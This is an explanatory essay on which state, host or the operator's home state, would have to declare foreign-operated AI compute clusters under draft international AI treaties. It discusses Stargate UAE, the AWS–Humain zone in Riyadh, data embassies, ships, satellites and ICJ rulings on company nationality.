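# Which State Must Declare an AI Compute Cluster That a Foreign Company Operates

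## Why two states could have to declare the same cluster

A compute cluster is a set of AI chips networked so that they can work on one job, such as training a single large model. The chips constantly exchange results as they work, so the network matters as much as the number of chips, and a thousand chips in ten unconnected buildings make ten small clusters. Cluster size is usually measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, maps large data centers in its *Satellite Explorer*, which lists the Colossus 1 site in Memphis, Tennessee at 276,000 H100-equivalents and 340 megawatts of power.

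Researchers have drafted texts for an international AI treaty under which states would have to declare their large clusters, though no such treaty is in force. In a declaration, a state would formally report to a treaty body that a cluster exists, where it is, how big it is and which company runs it. The treaty body would keep all the declarations in a register. States that want to limit the training of very capable models, or just to know who could train one, need something to count, and clusters are big, expensive and hard to hide, unlike algorithms or the people who write them.

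A treaty binds the states that join it, called its parties, but usually does not bind companies directly. If a cluster is missing from the register or its declared size looks wrong, the treaty body therefore cannot simply order the company to explain. It has to write to a government that is obliged to answer. If the treaty does not specify which government that is, two governments can each say the other is responsible.

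Satellite images provide only part of the missing information. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how analysts can find a data center in these images and estimate its power by counting the fans on its cooling units, but the images may not make clear who owns the chips or who uses them. Someone who knows the company's name has to provide it, and the company's identity can mean that a second state also has to declare the cluster.

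### Operator, host state and home state

Several companies can be involved in one cluster. One may own the building, another may own the chips, a third may keep the machines working and assign jobs to them, and customers may rent computing time. For example, Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as the user. The operator is the company that runs the cluster, whoever owns the building or rents the time. Basing a declaration on the operator makes sense because the operator has to know how many chips there are and how they connect, whereas a landlord may know only the electricity bill.

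The host state is the state where the cluster is located. The home state is the state whose nationality the operator holds. (Companies have a nationality in law much as people do, though the tests for it differ.) When an American company runs a cluster in Tennessee, the United States is both. When it runs one in Abu Dhabi, the United Arab Emirates is the host state and the United States is the home state, so the two need a rule for which of them must declare the cluster.

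### What each state may demand, and what it can enforce

Each of the two states can rest its claim on an old and widely accepted principle of international law.

Under the territorial principle, a state may make rules for what anyone does on its territory. A French visitor driving in England, for example, has to drive on the left. Under the nationality principle, a state may also make rules for its nationals, wherever they act. The United States requires its citizens to file American tax returns even if they live and work in Lisbon.

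Both principles can apply at once. The American in Lisbon may well have to file in Portugal too, and neither government is overstepping. Likewise, the host state and the home state of a cluster can both lawfully demand a report on it. Such overlap is normal, and states that dislike it write treaties to resolve it, as they have done with tax.

The two claims differ much more in what a state can do when someone ignores the rule. Lawyers distinguish the power to prescribe, or make binding rules, from the power to enforce, which includes inspecting, seizing and arresting. Congress prescribes when it requires the American in Lisbon to file a tax return. A Portuguese police officer enforces when she enters a Lisbon flat with a warrant. An American tax agent may not do the same, because a state may not enforce its law on another's territory without that state's consent. The United States can still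 fine the taxpayer and try to collect the money from a bank account in Ohio.

If an American company operated a cluster in Abu Dhabi, the US government could order it to report every chip and could punish it at its headquarters for lying. But the US could not send inspectors to the site without the United Arab Emirates' permission. The Emirati government could both order the report and inspect the site.

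### Stargate UAE

The best-known cluster of this kind is Stargate UAE, which is still under construction near the city of Abu Dhabi as the first phase of a larger UAE–US AI Campus. According to the announcement on the Emirati president's website, mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025), G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, is building the cluster, and two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, will operate it. The U.S. Department of Commerce also presented the campus as a joint venture, based on a technology framework between the two governments, in *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Neither government could plausibly tell a treaty body that it did not know about the campus.

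Almost everything physical about the project looks Emirati. According to Chavez's *U.S. AI Statecraft* (2025), a study for a Georgetown University research center, G42 reportedly owns and funds the site, and its data-center subsidiary Khazna probably handles design and construction. G42 probably owns the chips as well, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42.

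The American companies' role is to run the cluster, though it is slightly unclear where that role ends. According to Chavez, the Emirati side operates the facilities and the US firms operate the core AI systems, with the details still pending in October 2025. Someone who counted power and cooling as "operating" could call G42 an operator and the UAE a home state. Under the definition above, the operator is whoever runs the chips, so the operators are OpenAI and Oracle and the home state is the United States.

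OpenAI is also the main user in Epoch AI's listing, and its customers could be almost anywhere in the region. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* promised ChatGPT across the Emirates and computing capacity for users within 2,000 miles, an area with up to half the world's population.

The plan is for 1 gigawatt at Stargate UAE and 5 gigawatts on the whole campus. Epoch AI projects that the first gigawatt will hold about 2 million H100-equivalents in the first quarter of 2028, about seven times Colossus 1's total. As far as public evidence shows, none of it was running in late 2026. Epoch AI examined satellite images and found two partly built buildings and zero megawatts in use. More recently, Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reported that Khazna had finished the two buildings for the first 200 megawatts and was starting to commission them (test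 the equipment before regular use). Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, reported the same on 8 December. The partners had promised that these 200 megawatts would go live in 2026, so they had about three weeks left.

Iran began firing missiles and drones at its Gulf neighbours in 2026, and in March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. By September the UAE was likely to respond by spreading the later phases of the campus over several sites instead of one 10-square-mile campus, according to sources cited in *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned. Splitting the campus would not change the host state, but it could change the number of entries in a register, depending on whether the sites can work together on one job.

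According to the same report, Iran's armed forces released a video in April that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and included a map purporting to show its location, which was not publicly known. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops. Location is one of the basic items in a declaration. A host state under missile attack would presumably care a great deal about who declares the location and who can see it, and might not want to leave the declaration to another government.

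Ownership may soon change too. *Saudi’s Humain turns to outside investment* (Hancock, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that G42's executives have held preliminary talks with US companies about selling a majority stake. A sale would give the site's owner an American ultimate parent, the company at the top of a corporate group. A claim based on ownership may need revision after each such sale, but a claim based on territory would not, because the buildings stay where they are.

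### The AWS and Humain AI Zone in Riyadh

Saudi Arabia's projects run through Humain, an AI company that the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund set up in May 2025. One of them, the "AI Zone" in Riyadh, pairs Humain with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. In Amazon's *AWS and HUMAIN expand partnership* (2025), the two companies planned up to 150,000 AI chips, some from Nvidia and some Amazon's own Trainium chips. A declaration would have to convert that figure into H100-equivalents, which an outsider cannot do because the announcement doesn't say how many of each kind are planned.

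The public accounts differ slightly on who does what. According to Gulf Construction's *AWS, HUMAIN to set up unique Saudi AI zone*, AWS will deploy and manage the chips in a purpose-built Humain data center. Chavez, writing shortly before the 150,000-chip announcement, also expected AWS to operate the zone, but found no public disclosure of who would own the buildings. Amazon's own text says the two companies plan to "provide, deploy and manage" the chips together. If AWS alone is the operator, the home state is the United States. If Humain is also an operator, Saudi Arabia is both the host state and one of two home states. A treaty body could not settle this from press releases, so a declaration form needs a precise field for who operates the cluster.

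The intended users are Saudi businesses and government bodies, along with customers worldwide. It is doubtful that any of them could use the zone in late 2026. There seems to be no public report of chips running there. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) reports that Humain was still inviting bids in October 2026 to build a 100-megawatt AI data center in Riyadh, but it does not link that building to AWS. Saudi data centers of all kinds totaled 467 megawatts in the first quarter of 2026, according to official figures that Hancock cites.

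Other Saudi plans may not involve a second state. Chavez notes that Humain is to operate its own "AI factories" with Nvidia chips, which would make Saudi Arabia both the host state and the home state, even though the hardware is American. Elon Musk's company xAI announced a 500-megawatt data center with Humain, as Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI to Build 500 Megawatt Data Center in Saudi Arabia* (2025) reported, and this could make the United States a home state. An 84-megawatt Humain plan from October 2026 includes 50 megawatts for an undisclosed US customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Outsiders cannot tell whether the United States is a home state in that plan, because the customer may run the capacity or only rent it.

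Clusters located in one state and operated by a company from another will probably become more common. A preliminary US–UAE agreement would reportedly allow up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year into the Emirates. According to Chavez, 100,000 of these are expected to go to G42 and 400,000 to US firms building there. Opposition to data centers in the US also encourages companies to build abroad. *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*, from AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed AI data centers in their area, and describes US companies looking abroad for capacity.

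### The Abu Dhabi example

Real projects mix too many roles to test a rule cleanly, so an invented example helps. Suppose a US parent company runs a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents in Abu Dhabi through a subsidiary incorporated in the UAE, and an Emirati firm owns the building. In a variant, the parent uses a branch instead. A subsidiary is a separate company that can sign contracts and own chips, while a branch is the parent itself doing business at a foreign address.

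A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents is a realistic size. It would need about 50 megawatts at the ratio of computing to power that Epoch AI projects for Stargate UAE, or a little over 120 megawatts at the ratio for Colossus 1. Humain has set aside about 50 megawatts for an unnamed American customer. The arrangement also closely resembles a real one. Under a partnership that began in 2024, Microsoft runs its Azure cloud and AI systems inside data centers that G42 owns, and Chavez reports that the US government approved exports of advanced chips to a Microsoft-operated facility in the UAE that September.

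| | With a subsidiary | With a branch |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The UAE subsidiary | The US parent |
| Host state | UAE | UAE |
| Home state, by the operator's place of incorporation | UAE | United States |
| State of the ultimate parent | United States | United States |

The subsidiary in the third row is the difficult case, because a common legal test gives a company the nationality of the state where it was incorporated. By that test the subsidiary is Emirati, so the UAE is both host state and home state and the United States is neither, even though every important decision may come from an office in California. If the company operated through a branch instead, the United States would be the home state, with the same chips in the same building and perhaps the same staff. A treaty that relies on nationality therefore has to specify whether it means the nationality of the operator or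 of the ultimate parent. Otherwise, a company can choose its home state by deciding whether to set up a subsidiary or a branch.

Four questions follow for the treaty's drafters:

- Who declares? The UAE can claim the duty because the cluster stands on its soil, and the United States because an American company runs it, directly or through a subsidiary.
- What happens if both do? This is double declaration. The register could show 200,000 H100-equivalents where there are 100,000, especially if one entry carries the parent's name and the other the subsidiary's.
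- What happens if neither does? Each government may assume that the other has reported the cluster, or prefer that nobody does. One of them may also be a non-party, a state that has not joined the treaty and owes the treaty body nothing.
- Who can check? The UAE can send an inspector into the building. The United States can demand the parent's records at home. The treaty body can do neither unless a state has agreed to let it.

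## Declaration by the state where the cluster stands

Under a territorial rule, the host state declares every cluster on its soil, whichever company runs it. In the Abu Dhabi example, the UAE would report 100,000 H100-equivalents, whether the American parent used a subsidiary or a branch. The United States would report nothing, because none of the chips are on its territory.

This rule's main attraction is that it usually produces exactly one declaration per cluster. Except in a few disputed border areas, a building stands in one state, whereas a cluster's operator, owner and ultimate parent company can come from three different states. The same state also remains responsible for the declaration if the site's owner or operator changes.

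The host state also issues a cluster's building permit, approves its grid connection, clears its chips through customs and lets inspectors into the country. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets out a detailed draft treaty that relies heavily on these powers. The treaty would halt the development of AI far smarter than humans. It provides for on-site inspectors and might require that they be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours from an international airport. If the treaty body cannot verify what the chips are doing, the chips have to be powered off. For a cluster in Abu Dhabi, only the Emirati government can give the inspectors access to the site and cut the electricity if the operator refuses to power off the chips.

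A cluster's fixed location also helps establish who is responsible for a violation. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that enforcement requires knowing both that a violation occurred and who committed it. With good security along the supply chain, inspectors could trace a violation to a particular facility, its owner and its host state, and investigate from there.

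But the rule does not always identify a single state. Scher and colleagues treat chips as one networked cluster if they are in the same place, if their machines are linked at more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they are networked to work together. Data centers in Abu Dhabi and Riyadh that jointly trained a model would therefore be one cluster with two host states. Each state could declare the chips on its own soil and mention the link. The draft already requires parties to report how their chips are connected, so the treaty body could match the two entries.

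### What the host knows about the chips

A host state may know very little about the chips in a cluster on its territory. Suppose the Emirati authorities know only that the cluster draws 50 megawatts. Going by Epoch AI's figures, that could power about 40,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, depending on how efficient the chips are. Customs records would show how many chips came into the country, but not how many the operator has since connected, retired or moved. The UAE might end up declaring the company's own figures without being able to check them.

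The host can check those figures because the operator needs its permission to build, import and connect to the grid. As a condition of the permit, it can require the operator to provide a list of chips with their serial numbers, describe the network, report changes and let inspectors in. An operator that stopped reporting could lose its permit and its electricity, which would be far more expensive than complying.

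Inspectors can then check the list. In a method Baker describes, they pick a random sample of serial numbers and the operator shows them those chips. This reveals chips that have left the site. To find chips that the operator never reported, inspectors would count the chips in the server rooms and compare some of their serial numbers with the list. Hosts could also use sales records from chip distributors and interviews with technicians who build data centers, as Scher and colleagues suggest.

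Permit conditions work best before construction starts, when the company can still choose another site and the government has not yet granted the permit. For a cluster that is already running, the host state would probably need a new law. Gulf states also compete for these projects, and a government that has spent two years trying to attract an American company may not want to ask it awkward questions. A treaty would help because it would require every party to ask the same questions.

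None of this helps if the host wants to hide something. According to Baker, early nuclear safeguards (inspections to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons) concentrated on facilities that states had declared and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) later investigated undeclared facilities in four states, and in three of them, Syria, North Korea and Iran, it learned of the sites mainly or entirely from national intelligence agencies. A territorial rule therefore needs a source of information besides the host. For a foreign-run cluster, the operator's home state is an obvious one because it can demand the company's records.

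A dishonest host could hide a small cluster more easily than a large one. The annotated version of the MIRI draft on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book on superintelligence, predicts that data centers with 100,000 chips would be easy to find and those with 10,000 probably fairly easy. It describes detection as uncertain at 1,000 chips and says that clusters below 100 could become quite difficult to find. The UAE could hardly conceal the cluster in the Abu Dhabi example, though it could understate the number of chips. A cluster of 80 chips in an office basement might go unnoticed unless the local authorities looked for it.

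A host under threat of attack, like the UAE, may also have an honest reason to keep its clusters' locations secret. States have accepted similar risks before. As Baker notes, nearly all of them disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities were, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Their 1991 arms treaty, START I, kept the coordinates and site diagrams from the public by putting them in a classified agreement, and an AI treaty could do the same with part of its register.

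### How three draft treaties word the duty

None of the three drafts below plainly states that the host declares.

Baker's hypothetical treaty comes closest to requiring a declaration by the state where the cluster stands. Each party must ensure that advanced AI chips "in the state's territory" keep certain design features, including a unique identifier. A separate duty, which has no such territorial limit, requires parties to notify an international organization of the existence, locations, specifications and identifiers of advanced AI chips. Baker probably intends the same limit there, since he describes nuclear declarations as covering all the nuclear material in a state's territory. But a government that wanted to report less, or demand more from others, could cite the omission.

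*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), which proposes a ban on AI systems above a set amount of training computation, is worded even more loosely. Each party would "self-report the amount and locations of large concentrations of advanced hardware", but the treaty doesn't specify whose hardware or where it must be. The UAE could take this to mean hardware that Emirati companies run, and the United States could take it to mean hardware on American soil. Both would then have complied with the treaty as they understood it, but the Abu Dhabi cluster would be missing from the register. Other articles are more specific, with independent evaluators investigating within each party's borders and each party regulating developers who are active under its jurisdiction. Inspections would therefore be based on territory, while declarations could be based on either territory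 or the operator's nationality.

Scher and colleagues give the fullest version, in Article V of their draft. Each party ensures that all covered clusters "within their jurisdiction" are in facilities that it has declared to the treaty body. A cluster is covered if it exceeds 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, so the Abu Dhabi example is more than 6,000 times over the line. (A separate limit on memory stops people from evading the rule with slower chips.)

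Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, each party must find its covered clusters, move them into declared facilities where necessary, and send the treaty body a list of the chips' location, type, quantity and connections, plus serial numbers where available. It must then update the list at least every 90 days. A party must also give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. If the chips are moving between countries, both the sending and receiving parties must coordinate with the treaty body.

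Article II of the draft does not define "jurisdiction," although it defines 20 other terms and specifies how many bits per second make a network fast.

### Two readings of "jurisdiction"

"Jurisdiction" can refer to a place, as when a lawyer asks which jurisdiction a company is based in. It can also refer to a state's legal authority, which extends to its nationals abroad under the nationality principle. In the Abu Dhabi example, the two meanings give different lists of states that must declare the cluster.

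| | Jurisdiction means territory | Jurisdiction means territory plus nationals |
|---|---|---|
| A branch of the US parent operates the cluster | UAE | UAE and United States |
| A UAE subsidiary operates the cluster | UAE | UAE, and the United States only if the nationality of the ultimate parent counts |

The UAE has to declare in every case. Under Article V, then, the host's duty is never really in doubt, and the open question is whether the home state has to declare as well. That makes the ambiguity less dangerous than Miotti's, because it tends to produce a duplicate rather than a gap, at least while the host is a party. (The MIRI draft would deny AI chips to non-parties.)

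Different readings of the text could still cause trouble. The United States might list the clusters that American companies run in the Gulf, while China might leave out those that Chinese companies run in Malaysia. Both governments would have followed the text, but comparing their totals would give a misleading picture of how much computing capacity each country has.

Most of the evidence in the draft favors declaration by the state where the cluster stands. Article V requires parties to give inspectors timely access to facilities, transport hubs and records, and the United States cannot promise access to an Emirati airport. The article also describes gathering chips into declared facilities as a "domestic" process. In their notes on Article VIII, which restricts research, Scher and colleagues imagine a company in one jurisdiction whose employee in a second operates chips in a third, where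 "jurisdiction" clearly means a place. The commentary on If Anyone Builds It gives the job of overseeing a large data center to the "domestic government" and the treaty body, although the later paper refers instead to "the relevant parties".

General international law also tends to support declaration by the state where the cluster stands. A treaty binds each party in respect of its entire territory, unless the parties intended something else. The European Court of Human Rights has long treated a state's jurisdiction as mainly territorial, with exceptions such as foreign land that the state effectively controls.

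But some of the draft points toward the wider reading. Article I has each party prevent the development of superintelligence "within their borders and jurisdictions", and "jurisdictions" would be redundant if it only meant "borders". Under Article IV, parties have to report large training runs by "any entity within its jurisdiction". An American company is arguably within American jurisdiction wherever its chips are. If so, the United States would have to report the company's training run in Abu Dhabi under Article IV, but not the cluster that performed it under Article V. That might be a sensible division of labor, since the company plans the training run at its headquarters and the host state can see the building, but it would be better to choose it deliberately.

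### Territory, jurisdiction and control

The quickest fix would be to replace "within their jurisdiction" with "on their territory". This would settle the Abu Dhabi example, but it would leave out clusters outside every state's territory and would require the wrong state to declare some sites that another government runs.

Older arms control treaties deal with such places by referring to a state's territory, jurisdiction and control. The IAEA's model safeguards agreement (INFCIRC/153) covers peaceful nuclear activities within a state's territory, "under its jurisdiction or carried out under its control anywhere". Article IV of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention requires each party to prevent the banned activities "within the territory of such State, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere".

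The three terms overlap but are not the same:

- **Territory** is a place: the state's land, the sea up to 12 nautical miles from its coast, and the airspace above both.
- **Jurisdiction** is legal authority, which a state can have outside its territory, for example over a ship that flies its flag.
- **Control** is a fact. An army that occupies foreign land controls it, whether or not it has any right to be there.

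In these treaties, "control" means control by the state. An American company's control over its machines in Abu Dhabi does not put them under the control of the United States government, so this term would not require the United States to declare them. "Under its jurisdiction" again raises the question of whether a state's jurisdiction covers its nationals abroad. Drafters who borrow the formula would still have to specify whether it covers companies abroad, which the Chemical Weapons Convention addresses in a separate provision.

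The formula also works better for banning something than for counting it. If two states both forbid the same germ laboratory, the overlap does no harm and may help, but if both declare the same cluster, the register counts it twice. Nuclear accounting has the same problem when material crosses a border. The IAEA's model agreement solves it by making the exporting state responsible until the importing state takes over, which must happen by the time the material reaches its destination. A state does not become responsible merely because a shipment passes through its territory or travels under its flag.

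An AI treaty could use a similar order of priority. The state where a cluster stands would declare it by default. If the cluster is on no state's territory, the state with legal authority over the ship or spacecraft carrying it would declare it. If a host state had signed away its right to enter a site, the state that controls entry would declare the cluster, and the host state would confirm the address so that the treaty body could spot duplicate declarations.

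### Military bases and data embassies

A foreign military base normally remains the host state's territory, but the host's officials may not be able to enter it. Guantánamo Bay is the extreme case, because a 1903 agreement leaves Cuba "ultimate sovereignty" over the land while the United States exercises "complete jurisdiction and control". A purely territorial rule would require Cuba to declare an American military cluster there, even though Cuba could not count or inspect it. Under the order of priority above, the United States would declare it.

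Most bases are less clear-cut. If the US military installed a cluster at Al Dhafra in the UAE, which state had to declare it would depend on what the two governments had agreed about access, and such agreements mostly cover matters like criminal trials, taxes and customs. Whichever state declared it, the treaty body would probably learn less about it than about a commercial cluster. Scher and colleagues expect militaries and intelligence agencies to resist monitoring, and their draft allows more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites.

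Estonia's data embassy raises the same issue, though it involves no soldiers. It is a data center in Luxembourg that holds copies of critical Estonian government data and systems, so that Estonia could recover them after an attack at home. The two countries agreed on it in 2017. *A new framework for data embassies*, an article by the law firm Reed Smith, defines a data embassy as standing in one country but "under the legal jurisdiction and control of another". Under the nuclear formula, that definition would give Luxembourg the claim based on territory and Estonia the claims based on jurisdiction and control.

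A data embassy is not legally an embassy, and even an ordinary embassy is on the host's territory, although the host's police may not enter without permission. The Tony Blair Institute's *Digital Embassies and AI Sovereignty* (2026) explains that data embassies fall outside existing diplomatic law and rest on special agreements between two states. Estonia and Luxembourg agreed to interpret theirs in the spirit of the Vienna Convention, the main treaty on diplomatic relations. Under this model, the host guarantees security and non-interference, and the guest keeps authority over its data and systems, including encryption and access.

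The Estonian site is a backup facility and was not built as an AI cluster, but the Tony Blair Institute expects some states to use digital embassies, a broader version of the idea, to get AI computing capacity they cannot build at home. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) recommends that agreements for digital embassies clarify how the guest state's law governs the data, strictly define any request by the host state for access, and require each request to be logged.

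These protections mostly concern what is stored on the machines, whereas a declaration concerns how many machines there are. Luxembourg could promise never to read an Estonian file and still ask for the number of chips, their serial numbers and the network layout. The practical solution is to write an exception for declarations into the hosting agreement at the start, because a host that has promised non-interference in general terms would find it awkward to send in chip inspectors later.

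### Saudi Arabia's draft hub law

Saudi Arabia has proposed to offer such arrangements on a much larger scale. It released its draft Global AI Hub Law for public consultation in April 2025. The country has not enacted it, according to *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, an undated guide by the international law firm CMS. The draft is still a useful test because it separates degrees of foreign authority that the single word "embassy" covers.

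It describes three kinds of hub, each of which can be a whole data center or a clearly marked part of one. A private hub would be for the sole use of a foreign government, the "guest country". According to Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law*, the hub's staff, premises, data and technology would have immunities set out in an agreement between the two states. Saudi inspectors could presumably enter only as far as that agreement allowed. The guest country should therefore declare a private hub, or at least be required to give Saudi Arabia accurate figures.

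A virtual hub is an easier case. According to CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025), a company incorporated in Saudi Arabia would run it, and only the customers' content would fall under the courts of a foreign state. The building and the chips would stay under Saudi authority, so Saudi Arabia could declare them like any other cluster.

The extended hub lies in between and is the hardest to classify. A foreign company would run it under the guest country's law, and the guest government would have to guarantee the company's compliance. CMS notes that it is unclear whether these hubs would also get immunities, since the draft only hints at it. Suppose the AWS and Humain AI Zone in Riyadh became an extended hub with the United States as guest country. Its location would still favor declaration by Saudi Arabia, but Amazon would be following American law there, and the US government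 would have guaranteed Amazon's compliance to the Saudis. If Saudi inspectors kept the right to enter, Saudi Arabia should still declare the cluster, using figures that the American guarantee would cover.

Hubs like these might hold AI chips as well as files. In 2025, Computer Weekly reported that political analysts and industry insiders saw the proposed law as a way for Saudi Arabia to get AI chips that US export controls had kept from it.

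In all three cases, Saudi Arabia's Council of Ministers could end the arrangement, either to protect national security or because diplomatic relations with the guest country had ended. The law's protections would then normally continue for another 120 days while the data moved elsewhere. If Saudi Arabia ended the agreement, it would have to declare any chips that remained, so a treaty body should record the host state for every hub, even one that the guest declares.

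### Ships and satellites

A ship on the high seas is outside every state's territory, so if the rule were purely territorial, no state would have to declare a cluster on board. By the law of the sea, a ship sails under the flag of one state, and that state has exclusive jurisdiction over it on the high seas, with a few exceptions such as piracy, so the flag state would declare the cluster.

This closes the gap on paper but creates a practical one. Shipowners can choose their flag, and many register in countries such as Liberia or Panama with which they have little other connection. An American company could do the same with a floating cluster. The flag state's officials might never see the ship, and the state would have no grid connection to cut off. It would therefore lose most of a host's practical advantages while keeping the legal claim.

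Once the ship came within 12 nautical miles of Dubai, it would be in Emirati territory, and under a strict rule the UAE would have to declare the cluster until the ship left. It would be simpler to leave the duty with the flag state throughout and have the UAE report only clusters that stay longer than, say, one 90-day reporting period. A coastal state has jurisdiction over most platforms fixed to the seabed within 200 nautical miles of its coast, so it could declare a cluster on one much as it would a cluster on land.

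The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from claiming any part of space, so an orbital data center is not on any state's territory. Under Article VIII of the treaty, the state that has a space object on its registry retains "jurisdiction and control" over it, much as a state has jurisdiction over ships that fly its flag. That state would declare the data center. If several states had launched it together, they would have to settle which of them registers it. If a cluster consisted of many linked satellites on different registries, each state would declare the satellites on its own registry and note the links, as with the data centers in Abu Dhabi and Riyadh.

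Inspectors cannot visit a satellite in orbit, so the best time to count its chips is before launch. The state where the launch takes place could let inspectors in, even if another state will register the satellite. After launch, no permit office or power company has any control over the machines, but the state of registry can still give orders to the company that runs them from the ground.

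## Declaration by the state the company belongs to

Under a nationality rule, the home state declares every cluster that its companies operate, wherever the chips are. If the American parent in the Abu Dhabi example operated the cluster through a branch, the United States would report 100,000 H100-equivalents and the UAE would report nothing. The duty would stay with the United States even if the company moved the chips to Riyadh, put them on a Liberian-flagged ship or launched them into orbit.

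The best reason for such a rule is that the operator's headquarters already has most of the information. A cloud company cannot sell time on chips it has lost track of, so it keeps records of how many it has, where they are, how they are connected and which ones are broken. A host state can require the same figures as a condition of a permit, but it may be dealing with a local manager who gets them from headquarters. The home state can ask headquarters directly and prosecute executives there if they lie.

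*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) calls operators "jurisdictional hooks", meaning that operators give a government a legal basis to reach data centers outside its usual authority. Building on earlier research, the paper suggests that operators could keep records, check AI companies' commitments about how they use computing power, and enforce regulations. Of these three tasks, a declaration would require only record-keeping.

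The rule would also reduce paperwork, because a company with clusters in 20 countries could file with one government instead of 20, each with its own form and deadlines. If one American company ran linked data centers in Abu Dhabi and Riyadh, they would have two host states but only one home state. If a company moved chips from one country to another, its home state would only need to change an address on the list.

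However, the home state would mostly have to rely on documents. It could compare the company's list with invoices and export records, but it could not count the chips in Abu Dhabi without Emirati permission. It would also have to determine which companies belong to it, which is harder than it seems.

### Four tests of a company's nationality

Companies have no proof of nationality that every state accepts, as people do with passports. The Chemical Weapons Convention largely avoids this problem because its duty concerning nationals abroad covers only natural persons (human beings). An AI treaty could hardly leave companies out, since they run most of the clusters. Its drafters would have to choose among four tests of a company's nationality, or combine them.

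Under the simplest test, a company belongs to the state under whose law it is incorporated. Anyone can look this up in a company register, and there is nearly always one answer. But creating a company can take a few days and cost very little, so an operator that disliked its government's reporting rules could set up a subsidiary elsewhere and transfer the cluster to it without moving any chips or employees.

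Under a test based on the company's seat, or headquarters, a company belongs to the state where its directors actually manage the business. This test has a long tradition in continental Europe. An empty office with a nameplate would not count as a seat, but it can be unclear where management happens. For example, a subsidiary may have a chief executive in Abu Dhabi who needs approval from the parent company in California for every large purchase, and a board that meets by video.

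Under the ultimate-parent test, the declaring state is the one that the company at the top of the group belongs to, even if a subsidiary operates the cluster. To escape the test, the whole group would have to move, which would be extremely disruptive for a company like Microsoft. The test still needs a rule for whether the parent belongs to the state where it is incorporated or the state where it has its headquarters.

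Under an ownership test, a company belongs to the state whose nationals own a set share of it, usually at least half. Private companies often keep their shareholders secret, and large listed companies may not know all of theirs.

Even the more traditional tests can point to two states. In a debate at the International Law Commission, which drafts rules of international law for the UN, one speaker called it an error to rule out dual nationality for companies. The speaker noted, according to the UN record, that companies are quite often formed in one state and have their registered office in another.

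### Barcelona Traction and Diallo

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which settles legal disputes between states, has ruled in several cases about companies with foreign owners. Two of these judgments deal most directly with which state a company belongs to.

Barcelona Traction, a company incorporated in Canada, supplied electricity in Spain, and Belgium said that many of its shareholders were Belgian. After a Spanish court declared the company bankrupt in 1948, Belgium brought a claim against Spain for the shareholders' losses. The ICJ (1970) rejected the claim because any wrong had infringed the rights of the company, which was Canadian, and had only harmed the shareholders' interests.

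The Court said that, under the traditional rule, a company belongs to the state where it is incorporated and has its registered office. It noted that some states also require the company to have its seat or center of control in their territory, or their nationals to own a large part of its shares. But it found that no absolute test of a "genuine connection" had won general acceptance. The Court also pointed out that Barcelona Traction had been Canadian for over 50 years, had kept its accounts and share registers in Canada and had held board meetings there for many years. Doing business abroad from the start did not weaken this link. By the same reasoning, a company incorporated and managed in the United States would still be American even if all its clusters were in the Gulf.

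The ICJ's *Ahmadou Sadio Diallo* (2007) concerned a Guinean businessman who had founded one company in Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, helped create another and come to control both. Zaire expelled him in the 1990s, and Guinea brought a case on behalf of Diallo and his companies, arguing that it was virtually impossible to tell him apart from them. The Court let Guinea defend Diallo's personal rights and his direct rights as a shareholder but refused, by 14 votes to one, to let it defend the companies, because they were Congolese.

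On this reasoning, the UAE subsidiary in the Abu Dhabi example is Emirati even if its American parent owns every share. International lawyers have proposed a narrow exception for shell companies, which applies only if foreigners control the company, it does no substantial business where it was incorporated, and its management and financial control are both in another state. The subsidiary would not qualify, because running 100,000 chips in Abu Dhabi is clearly substantial business. A Cayman Islands company that ran the same cluster for its American owners could count as American if its management and financial control were in California.

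Both judgments concern diplomatic protection, in which a state takes up a claim against another state for wronging one of its nationals. They determine which state may bring a claim over an injury to a company, not which state may regulate the company, let alone which must report its chips. The Court also preferred a single state for a reason specific to diplomatic protection, which was that claims by several shareholders' governments would cause confusion. Double declaration could cause similar confusion, but a treaty body can cross-check two reports more easily than a government can defend itself against two lawsuits.

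The judgments would matter most if an AI treaty referred to "nationals" without defining the word. A government that wanted to report less could then cite the judgments to justify leaving out every foreign subsidiary.

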